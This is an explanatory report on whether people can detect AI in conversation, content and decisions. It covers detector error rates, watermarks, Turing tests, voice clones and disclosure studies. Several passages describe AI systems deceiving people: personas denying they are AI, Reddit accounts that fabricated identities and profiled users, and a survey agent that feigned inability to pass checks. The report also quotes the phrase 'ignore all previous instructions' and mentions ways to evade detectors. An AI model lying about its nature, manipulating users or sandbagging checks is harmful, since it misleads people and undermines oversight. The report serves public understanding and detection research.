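# Can people reliably know when they are interacting with or affected by AI?

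## Ways of finding out that AI is involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold conversations, write text, produce images, audio and video, and help employers decide whom to interview. The public came to know generative AI, which produces new content from a short instruction, mostly through ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Much of what these systems produce looks and sounds like human work, so people may not know that AI made it. Engineers have built signals into AI output that software can read. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to add such signals and to tell people when AI is involved. According to the European Commission, both kinds of requirement apply in the European Union (EU) from 2 August 2026.

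Search Engine Journal's *Pew* reports that 76% of the 5,000 American adults surveyed for the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* called it extremely or very important to know whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people. Only 12% felt confident that they could tell the difference themselves. They were right to doubt themselves, though how much better anyone can do depends on where the AI appears and who is willing to help.

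### Conversation, content and decisions

Finding out whether the other party in a conversation is an AI is most useful while the conversation is still going on. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate problem in *Disclosure By Design*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. Someone who phones customer support and reaches a synthetic voice has no screen to show a notice, and software that analyses a recording afterwards is too late to help. People who guess wrong may give away private information, trust advice more than they should or fall for a fraud. But a conversation is also the only situation in which a person can simply ask whether they are dealing with an AI.

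An essay, photograph or voice recording usually reaches people long after someone made it, with nobody there to question. But they can go back to it, send it to an expert or run software on it. "Made by AI" covers a wide range, however. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, distinguish a human text that someone tidied with an AI tool from one that a model wrote entirely from a short prompt. Readers who see only the label "AI-generated" often assume the second even when the first is true. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, an early survey of the field published by the Mozilla Foundation, compared the range to food, from raw ingredients to ultra-processed products. A yes-or-no test has to draw a line somewhere on that range, and people can disagree about where without making a factual mistake.

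Someone subject to a decision has even less evidence of whether AI was involved. A rejected job applicant receives at most a rejection letter, which reads the same whether or not software scored the application. Eightfold AI sells software that scores applicants from zero to five on how well they fit a position (Tech Brew, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes a lawsuit that workers filed against the company on 20 January 2026 over what they call "hidden" reports. The workers argue that applicants had no chance to correct mistakes in these reports. Eightfold denies taking data from social media and considers the allegations baseless, but it does not dispute the scoring.

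Rankings can also influence people without their noticing. In *The Ranking Effect*, a 2025 study of the discussion site Reddit, a post's position in the feed strongly influenced which posts participants picked, although they rarely named position as a reason. The paper also cites an older study in which more than half of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm curated their news feed. That sample is small, and awareness may well have risen since.

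### Four ways of finding out, and who has to cooperate

A person can find out about AI in four ways, which differ most in whose help they need.

| Way of finding out | Who must cooperate | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| One's own judgement | Nobody | Conversation and content |
| A detector that studies the content | The detector's supplier, but not the AI's maker | Content, including a saved conversation |
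| A mark left by the maker | The AI's maker, and everyone who handles the content afterwards | Mainly content |
| Disclosure | The organisation using the AI, the publisher, or the developer of a system that identifies itself | All three situations |

People can judge for themselves whether content is AI-generated, which is free and immediate but unreliable. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Accuracy was mostly near chance, which is 50% when there are two options. Voices were somewhat easier to judge than images, and images were easier than text. Ramos computed the uncertainty from the number of judges, and several studies had fewer than ten, so "no better than chance" sometimes reflects a tiny sample. But two studies with more than 500 participants each also found that people couldn't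 tell the difference, while 576 Hungarian readers were 66% accurate on narrative texts.

A detector is software that estimates whether content came from AI. Some detectors analyse the content, such as phrases that language models use often, and need nothing from the AI's maker. Others look for a mark that the maker added deliberately. The mark may be a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content (for text, in the choice of words), or provenance metadata, which is information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. The main open standard for provenance metadata is Content Credentials, also known as C2PA.

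Policy papers often use "watermark" loosely. *AI Watermarking* (2026) separates patterns that people can see, such as a picture agency's logo, from those that only an algorithm can find. Some of the hidden ones need a secret key to read, so the AI's maker has to both add the mark and let people check for it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, opens its text watermark detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, and to some businesses, according to the terms in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, points out that detectors also tend to read only one company's marks, so a person with a suspicious picture may have to try several.

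Disclosure is any act of telling people that AI is involved, such as a label on a picture, a notice in a chat window, or a chatbot's own answer to the question "Are you human?" According to Gausen and colleagues, the business that puts the AI in front of customers controls the notices and can leave them out. The developer shapes what the model answers about itself, though the business's instructions can suppress that answer too. When AI is used to make a decision about an applicant, disclosure is usually the applicant's only way of finding out, because they have no output to inspect. EU law therefore requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to explain certain high-risk decisions to the people they affect (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

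### Error rates and base rates

A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI content that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human content that it wrongly flags as AI. A teacher or editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that this particular text came from AI. That likelihood depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of AI texts among all the texts that went through the detector.

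Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and someone runs 1,000 texts through it, of which 100 come from AI. It flags 95 of the AI texts and 9 of the 900 human texts. That makes 104 flags, and 91% of them are right. Now let only 10 of the 1,000 come from AI. The detector flags nine or ten of those, plus about ten of the 990 human texts, so about half of the flags fall on human writers. In general:

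share of flags that are right = (T × b) / (T × b + F × (1 − b))

Here T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and b the base rate. When b is small, F matters far more than T. In the second case, a detector that caught every AI text would still be wrong in about half of its flags, whereas cutting F to 0.1% would make about 90% of the flags right. The person reading the result seldom knows b.

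False positive rates vary widely between detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study, compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, an open-source one. The commercial detectors had false positive rates below 1%, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. RoBERTa's ranged from about 30% to 78%. At 30%, a detector would wrongly flag 270 of the 900 human texts in the first example. Even if it also caught all 100 AI texts, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

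A detector that flags no human writing in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. When the research group Epoch AI ran 495 human passages through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero in 2026, neither flagged any as AI-written. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no errors in 495 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, 1,000 texts that included 10 by AI would produce around six false flags and nine or ten correct ones. The uncertainty is larger still because the passages came from only 99 authors.

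### Why a missing mark proves little

Human writing should almost never contain a particular company's watermark by accident. Unless someone has forged the mark by placing a valid-looking one on content the company's AI did not make, detecting it is good evidence that the AI was involved. But the AI may not have written the content. Anthropic warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate or convert files, and that the result can carry a mark even when the ideas or the text came from somewhere else. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026), a critique of current labelling, adds that watermarks cannot show how much a person contributed or why they used the tool.

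Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a lot of AI content never had a mark or has lost it. The model may have been released before its maker began marking output. The passage may be very short, or someone may have paraphrased or translated it. A screenshot can strip a file's metadata. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* adds that some pictures are too simple to hold a watermark and some edits too small to leave one. A check with one company's key cannot detect content from any other company's AI. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that the company's check can neither confirm that a person wrote a text nor tell whether a different AI did.

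Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 texts came from AI, and that 40 of those 100 still carry a mark that the available detector can read. Those 40 are almost certainly from AI. The other 960 texts show no mark, but 60 of them also came from AI. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a text came from AI only a little, from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI designed its public checker for images and audio with this in mind. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the tool gives no definite verdict when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

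### Careless users, evaders and open-weight models

How well these methods work depends on the person producing the content. Detectors work well when a careless user passes on AI output unchanged. When Epoch AI asked three leading models for texts with a prompt of a few words, none of the three detectors it tried missed more than 2 of the 297 texts. A watermark also survives plain copying and pasting.

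Someone who wants to hide AI use can make the same models' text harder to detect. When Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in that author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the texts. Epoch AI did not try paraphrasing software or editing by hand, so a determined person could probably evade detection more often. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to remain after light editing, but not after a complete rewrite.

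Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, can avoid the maker's marking without any tricks. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's overview, states that there is no practical way to force a watermark onto a model that someone else has downloaded. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the marking law, makes allowances for open-source systems. Signatories must forbid their users to strip metadata marks, but for open-source systems a reminder in the documentation is enough. A business with nothing to hide may also choose an open-weight model for its price or for privacy and send out unmarked text without thinking about it. Success in detecting careless users' AI text is therefore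 weak evidence about the other two groups.

### What "reliably" requires

The same code comes closest to an official standard. It asks companies for marks and detectors that are effective, reliable, robust and able to work across different companies' systems. Effective means that people can access and understand the results. Reliable means accurate on unaltered content of different lengths and kinds. Robust means that the marks and detectors keep working after compression, cropping or a screenshot, and under deliberate attack. The European Commission's text calls for low error rates but sets no figure, and it gives no numerical measure of effectiveness.

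The code's drafters judged that, as of June 2026, detectors that study unmarked content were not mature enough for these requirements, and the code leaves them optional. Commercial detectors do well on plain AI text, but the code also covers pictures, sound and video, and it takes into account attempts to evade detection, which text detectors handle less well.

A person who wants to know reliably whether AI is involved needs a method that seldom misses AI and seldom mistakes a human for AI. The method has to work after ordinary copying and editing, and also when someone is trying to defeat it. An ordinary person also has to be able to use it when the answer matters, since an expert who identifies a cloned voice a week after the victim has sent the money is too late to prevent the loss.

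Outside a laboratory, people often get no warning that AI might be involved, so they have no reason to check. Ramos reviewed a study in which 21 women chatted with a partner that might be a human or an AI. Participants who were told this beforehand judged correctly 85% of the time, while those who were not told judged correctly 52% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

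## Telling an AI from a person in conversation

Turing test scores probably overestimate how well ordinary people can detect an AI by talking to it. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then picks the one who seems to be the person. Judges can ask anything they like, and they know that exactly one of the two is a machine, which helps because people who expect an AI are better at spotting one. Someone arguing on a forum or phoning a bank rarely has either advantage.

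### Five minutes with a person and a machine

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, the judge had five minutes to chat in two side-by-side windows. The AI's replies arrived after a short delay that grew with the length of the message, so an instant answer couldn't give it away.

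The study tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and Llama were each tested with two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included background such as recent news. The longer set added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

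| System | Persona | Students who picked it as the human | Prolific judges who did | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges did much worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with a persona. The conversations therefore did contain usable clues, since reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real student does. This also helped ELIZA, which some judges picked as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

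The models seemed human mostly because they were instructed to adopt a persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models could seem human but were less able to work out how. They convinced people by making human-like mistakes rather than by showing wide knowledge. People therefore have a fair chance of spotting a chatbot that hasn't been given a persona, but anyone who wants to deceive them only has to write better instructions, which takes no technical skill.

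### Which questions helped

Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in half. They asked directly whether their partner was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tricks worked or whether people who were already good at the game happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suspect this is because models have learned from a great deal of writing about love, or the feeling of wind on one's face.

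Judges also did well when they picked a partner as the human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. An operator can defeat this clue by telling the model to act ignorant. The students could also ask about campus slang and lunch spots. They were more accurate than the Prolific judges, though most of them still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots often, were no better than the rest.

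### Longer talks and other judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15 minutes, 205 new Prolific participants and nearly three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. They picked ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4.5's, which could be due to the extra time, the different model or the different participants. Even with 15 minutes, judges did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 or Llama with the persona from a person.

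Games in the Finnish version of the test lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the machine to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona instructions from the same description of the experiment that the human players received. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

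Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly at the end, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure to count either way. With so few judges, the true accuracy could be between roughly 30% and 65%. Each participant was also answering someone else's questions while judging, which probably made judging harder. The result still rules out the easy detection that Segersven and Henttonen had predicted.

Half of the judges began by looking at language, such as slang, typos or a missing comma. In rounds where judges relied on such cues, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. Asking about memories, tastes and feelings did somewhat better than chance, though the judges who did so ended up less confident than the others. Probing for known weaknesses of language models also did somewhat better than chance, but judges tried it in only 24 of 178 rounds. The result for personal questions doesn't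 fit well with the American test, where questions about human experiences were among the worst. I would not expect a list of questions that works for one model and one group of people to work for another, and the two tests give little reason to think otherwise.

Nobody has run this kind of test with a large group of experts. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Shared experience may still help people recognize an AI, at least where little of that experience has been written down. Companies have released newer models since all of these tests.

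### Voices on the phone

A voice gives the listener cues that typed words lack, such as breathing, rhythm and hesitation. It also lets the caller imitate a specific person. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters are estimated to have received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, using a voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs that costs as little as $5 a month.

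*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used the same company's service to clone 220 American speakers. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they typically answered yes about 80% of the time. They seldom answered yes when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering yes to everything. Recognising a relative's voice on the phone is therefore poor evidence that the relative is calling.

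In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, so a listener who hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would also hang up on a third of the real callers. Accuracy rose with clip length, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds, so a whole phone call might be easier to judge.

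In most other experiments, listeners also do a little better than chance. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, summarised in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), put average accuracy on fake audio at 62%, but that estimate rests on only eight results and has a wide margin of error. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones can sound as real as human recordings but not more real, whereas GPT-4.5 seemed more human than real people in text. They had removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and the artificial recordings, which took away some of the cues that a caller's voice would normally carry.

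Those cues can also mislead. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had human speakers and AI voices read the same openings of scam calls, with every "uh" and "um" scripted. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. The listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices had too, and often felt fairly sure of wrong answers. The exact figure deserves little weight because there were only two human speakers, and people reading scripted hesitations aloud may well sound artificial.

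Machines had more trouble passing as human in live conversation, at least in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine systems that listen and reply in speech, and asked 397 people to judge the recordings. Listeners took the machine for a human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system. They recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The machines spoke with too regular a rhythm, stressed the wrong words and hardly ever hesitated, though what they said was rarely the problem.

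Li and colleagues also had voice software read prepared dialogues, and listeners mistook those recordings for people more often than they did most of the live systems. A scam call that plays a prepared message may therefore be harder to recognise as AI than one in which an AI improvises. This may have changed, since the listeners' judgements date from September 2025 or earlier and developers can work on rhythm and hesitation.

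It is less clear whether people can learn to hear the difference. In Li and colleagues' test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Familiarity made no difference in Jones and Bergen's text chats. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not improve their answers.

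### Asking the system what it is

If listening closely is unreliable, a person can still ask. Gausen and colleagues want models themselves to be built to state clearly that they are AI whenever a user directly asks whether they are an AI or a human. They call this disclosure by design.

The definition depends on what counts as asking. "Are you a human?" counts because no system can truthfully answer yes. "Are you my girlfriend?" doesn't count, because Gausen and colleagues treat being a girlfriend as a role an AI can play. "What was your childhood like?" doesn't count either, because it only implies a human life. A user can ask at any point in a role-play, and the model should then step out of character, answer and offer to continue. Under these rules, most of the small talk in Jones and Bergen's games would not have required a model to reveal that it was an AI.

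To find out how models behave now, Gausen and colleagues put 20 versions of the question to six text systems: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next and EVI, a model from the voice company Hume. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI in speech. Before each question, the model received one of 35 system prompts, which are instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per text model. They counted evasive answers as failures to disclose.

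- With a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, most systems disclosed almost every time. EVI did so much less often.
- With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, disclosure fell below 50% in most of the text models. A longer description of the character tended to lower it further.
- An instruction never to break character lowered it again.
- With an instruction never to admit to being an AI, every text system disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of tests.

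The drop with a simple persona is the most worrying for everyday use, because no one has asked the model to lie. A company that gives its support agent a name and a personality could accidentally stop it from answering honestly. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern, so results from typed chats don't carry over to phone calls. Each test was a single question in English, and a user who kept pressing might get a different answer.

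Gausen and colleagues also tried putting "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the top of the instructions. When the operator's instructions also forbade disclosure, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. They therefore propose building disclosure in during training. Developers could reward honest answers about identity, write the rule into the principles that a model learns to follow, or train the model on instructions meant to suppress disclosure. They also suggest a separate filter that would catch questions about identity and correct the reply. They advise against a universal "safe word" that would force any AI to identify itself, partly because attackers would know which phrase to disable.

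### What a denial is worth

A conversation partner that says it is an AI almost certainly is one, since few people would claim to be a machine except as a joke. A denial is reliable only if the system's operator is honest.

Suppose that 200 accounts message someone, and 100 of them are AI systems whose operators have told them to hide it. The person asks every account whether it is human. At the rate Gausen and colleagues measured, one or two of the AI systems would say they are AI. Almost half of the roughly 199 accounts claiming to be human would be AI, so asking would help very little. If the same 100 systems instead had plain assistant instructions and 99 of them answered honestly, only one of the 101 remaining accounts would be AI. The person would see the same "I'm human" in both cases and could not tell which instructions were behind it.

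Better training would help most with a careless company that gives its support agent a name. It would also make deception harder, because one line of instructions would no longer be enough. But four of the six text models in the test are open-weight, and someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop admitting that it is an AI. The EU and California have both adopted a legal duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but these laws mainly affect operators who intend to obey them.

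### The Reddit experiment

People also have to suspect an AI before they think to ask, and on a busy forum they may have no reason to. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and reward the comments that change their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were written by AI, although the forum's rules required it.

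In some comments, the AI falsely claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

The forum's members did not uncover any of this. The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after the fact, and the moderators told the members in late April. The researchers' draft paper reported that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This does not rule out suspicion, because the forum also forbids members to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, and some may have had doubts and kept quiet. After strong protests from the moderators and Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

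An individual member had very little to notice, because a few well-argued paragraphs are normal on a forum devoted to argument. Members could not check the personal stories, and politeness discourages people from questioning a stranger who says he survived a rape. A member could have looked through the account's history for contradictions, but few people do that before replying. A member who asked the account directly would have had to rely on an answer from the people who had chosen to conceal the AI.

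### AI respondents in online surveys

Survey researchers look for machines among their respondents because they pay strangers for answers and have long had trouble with bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested their defences in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). He built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires as an invented person with a set age, income, education level and political views.

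The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and it typed its written answers letter by letter, with typos. Some checks set tasks that an AI can do but most people can't, and the agent passed those by pretending it couldn't do them. The persona models in the Turing test also benefited from seeming ignorant.

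Each completed survey cost about five cents, far less than a human respondent usually earns. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. He built the agent as a demonstration, so his results show that such respondents can get through, but not how many already do.

A researcher who suspects that machines answered a survey can compare thousands of answers, look for odd patterns, or recruit people by post and check who they are. These options cost more than an ordinary online survey, and only someone who holds the data can use them. A newspaper reader sees a percentage, which looks the same whether people or machines supplied the answers.

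## Recognising AI-written text without a watermark

People seldom wonder whether AI wrote a message they receive. Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and Jiaqi Zhu showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. They told one group that a person wrote the messages, another that AI did, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing, as in everyday life. Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that the fourth group judged the senders just as favourably as the group told that a person wrote the messages. Readers who were told that AI wrote the messages thought much less of the senders. If many people in the fourth group had suspected AI, their ratings should have fallen between those of these two groups.

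People who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who rarely or never used it. Suspicion is probably more common at universities, where teachers already look out for AI.

### Ordinary readers and practised ones

Most readers also do badly when asked to judge whether a text is AI-written, but a few do very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press, and AI wrote the other half from the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Their average confidence was still about 4 out of 5.

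The other five used chatbots heavily for work such as editing and copywriting. On the same 60 articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that AI had paraphrased and some it had written with instructions to avoid typical AI phrasing. Their majority verdict was wrong on one article, an AI text they judged to be human.

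These readers mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. Some noticed that every person quoted in an article talked the same way. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more correct grammar than machines, when the opposite is true.

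Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One expert treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. That reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote under instructions to evade detection. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. All the AI articles came from models released in 2024, and a reader who has learned the words typical of one model may have to learn a new set for the next.

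In one study, admissions officers recognised AI-written essays better than chance, but not reliably. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American public policy programme to rate up to 100 essays each on how likely AI was to have written them. In a random pair of one AI essay and one human essay, the officers' ratings would rank the AI essay as more AI-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study counted essays as AI-written if the detector GPTZero had classified them that way, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes could be the detector's.

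### What a warning changed

People might write differently if they expect an AI detector to check their text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges read one text by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time.

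The warning seems to have changed how people worked more than what they handed in. Warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but the typical text in both groups was almost a copy of one of the chatbot's replies. The two groups' texts also had similar vocabulary and sentence lengths.

One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the warned group's share falls to 52%, close enough to half that chance could explain it. Tabach also alternated participants between the groups instead of assigning them at random, and judges saw the same 41 texts repeatedly. A larger experiment might find a real effect, but this one is weak evidence for it.

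### How a trained classifier works

Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per text, so a panel of five costs $10 per text, compared with a few cents for a commercial detector. Most of these detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort texts into categories.

To train a detector, the developer collects many texts by people and many by AI models, ideally on similar subjects and of similar length, so that the detector can't just learn to recognise a topic. Training adjusts the detector until it gives high scores to the AI texts and low scores to the human ones. It can use any difference in wording or structure, including patterns that nobody could easily describe. According to Epoch AI, the detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and training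 it again on those.

According to Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero measures perplexity, which is how surprising the word choices are, and burstiness, which is how much that surprise varies over the text. AI text tends to be more predictable and more even than human text.

The result is a score s, usually between 0 and 1, and the detector flags a text when s reaches a threshold τ. Both kinds of error depend on that threshold:

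false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ, given a human text)

miss rate = P(s < τ, given an AI text)

Raising a detector's threshold for labelling text as AI-written makes it wrongly flag less human writing but miss more AI text. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas measured this trade-off in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 0.5% of GPT-4.1 passages. At 0.9, it flagged no human passages and missed 1.6% of GPT-4.1 passages.

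Each detector has its own scale, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that AI wrote the text. For restaurant reviews, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for Pangram and 0.95 for GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution decide what rate of false accusations it can accept, say 0.5%, then set the threshold to match. Under that limit, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

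### Error rates in independent tests

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres. The average length ranged from 80 words for Amazon reviews to 967 for novel excerpts, with blogs, news, restaurant reviews and résumés in between. Four AI models wrote matching passages.

Later tests used other kinds of text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested two detectors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published papers and new abstracts that Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the same papers. The table gives the results for AI text that nobody had tried to disguise.

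| Test | Text | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Six genres, 80 to 967 words on average | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| | | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| | | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science, about 500 words | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| | | Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% |
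| *Synthetic Sources?* | Abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and news | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013–15, 25 to 500 words | Pangram | 0% | 3% |
| | | GPTZero | 0% | 16% |

The ranges in the first three rows run from the best genre to the worst, which was usually short reviews. They make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre after seeing the results, which a customer can't do. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most 4% in any genre with the tuned thresholds. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human-written passages.

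Other products do far worse. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial of detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram and Grammarly made no mistakes, while Sidekicker rated every article as mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are too few to rank the good detectors, but enough to show that Sidekicker is too unreliable to use.

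Testers have to use old writing to be sure that no AI was involved. When Karr and colleagues ran abstracts from 2023 to 2025 through the same detectors, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts. Some of the flagged abstracts were surely written with AI and others may only resemble AI writing, but nobody knows how many belong to each group. People may also have picked up phrases from chatbots since 2022, in which case tests on older writing would understate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing today.

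### Short texts and mixed texts

Short texts give classifiers little evidence. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of AI-written Amazon reviews, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written ones. Pangram missed at most 1.5% and wrongly flagged 2%. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. GPTZero and Pangram had much higher miss rates on short news items, but there seem to have been only about nine of those for each model.

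Texts that a person wrote and AI then revised are harder to classify, partly because people disagree about how they should be classified. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of existing abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised older abstracts and 80% of the revised recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat these revisions as a stand-in for the language help that many universities allow, but their instruction asked for a rewrite, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. A detector that flags such an abstract correctly identifies the AI's wording, but the result doesn't show whose research and argument the abstract contains.

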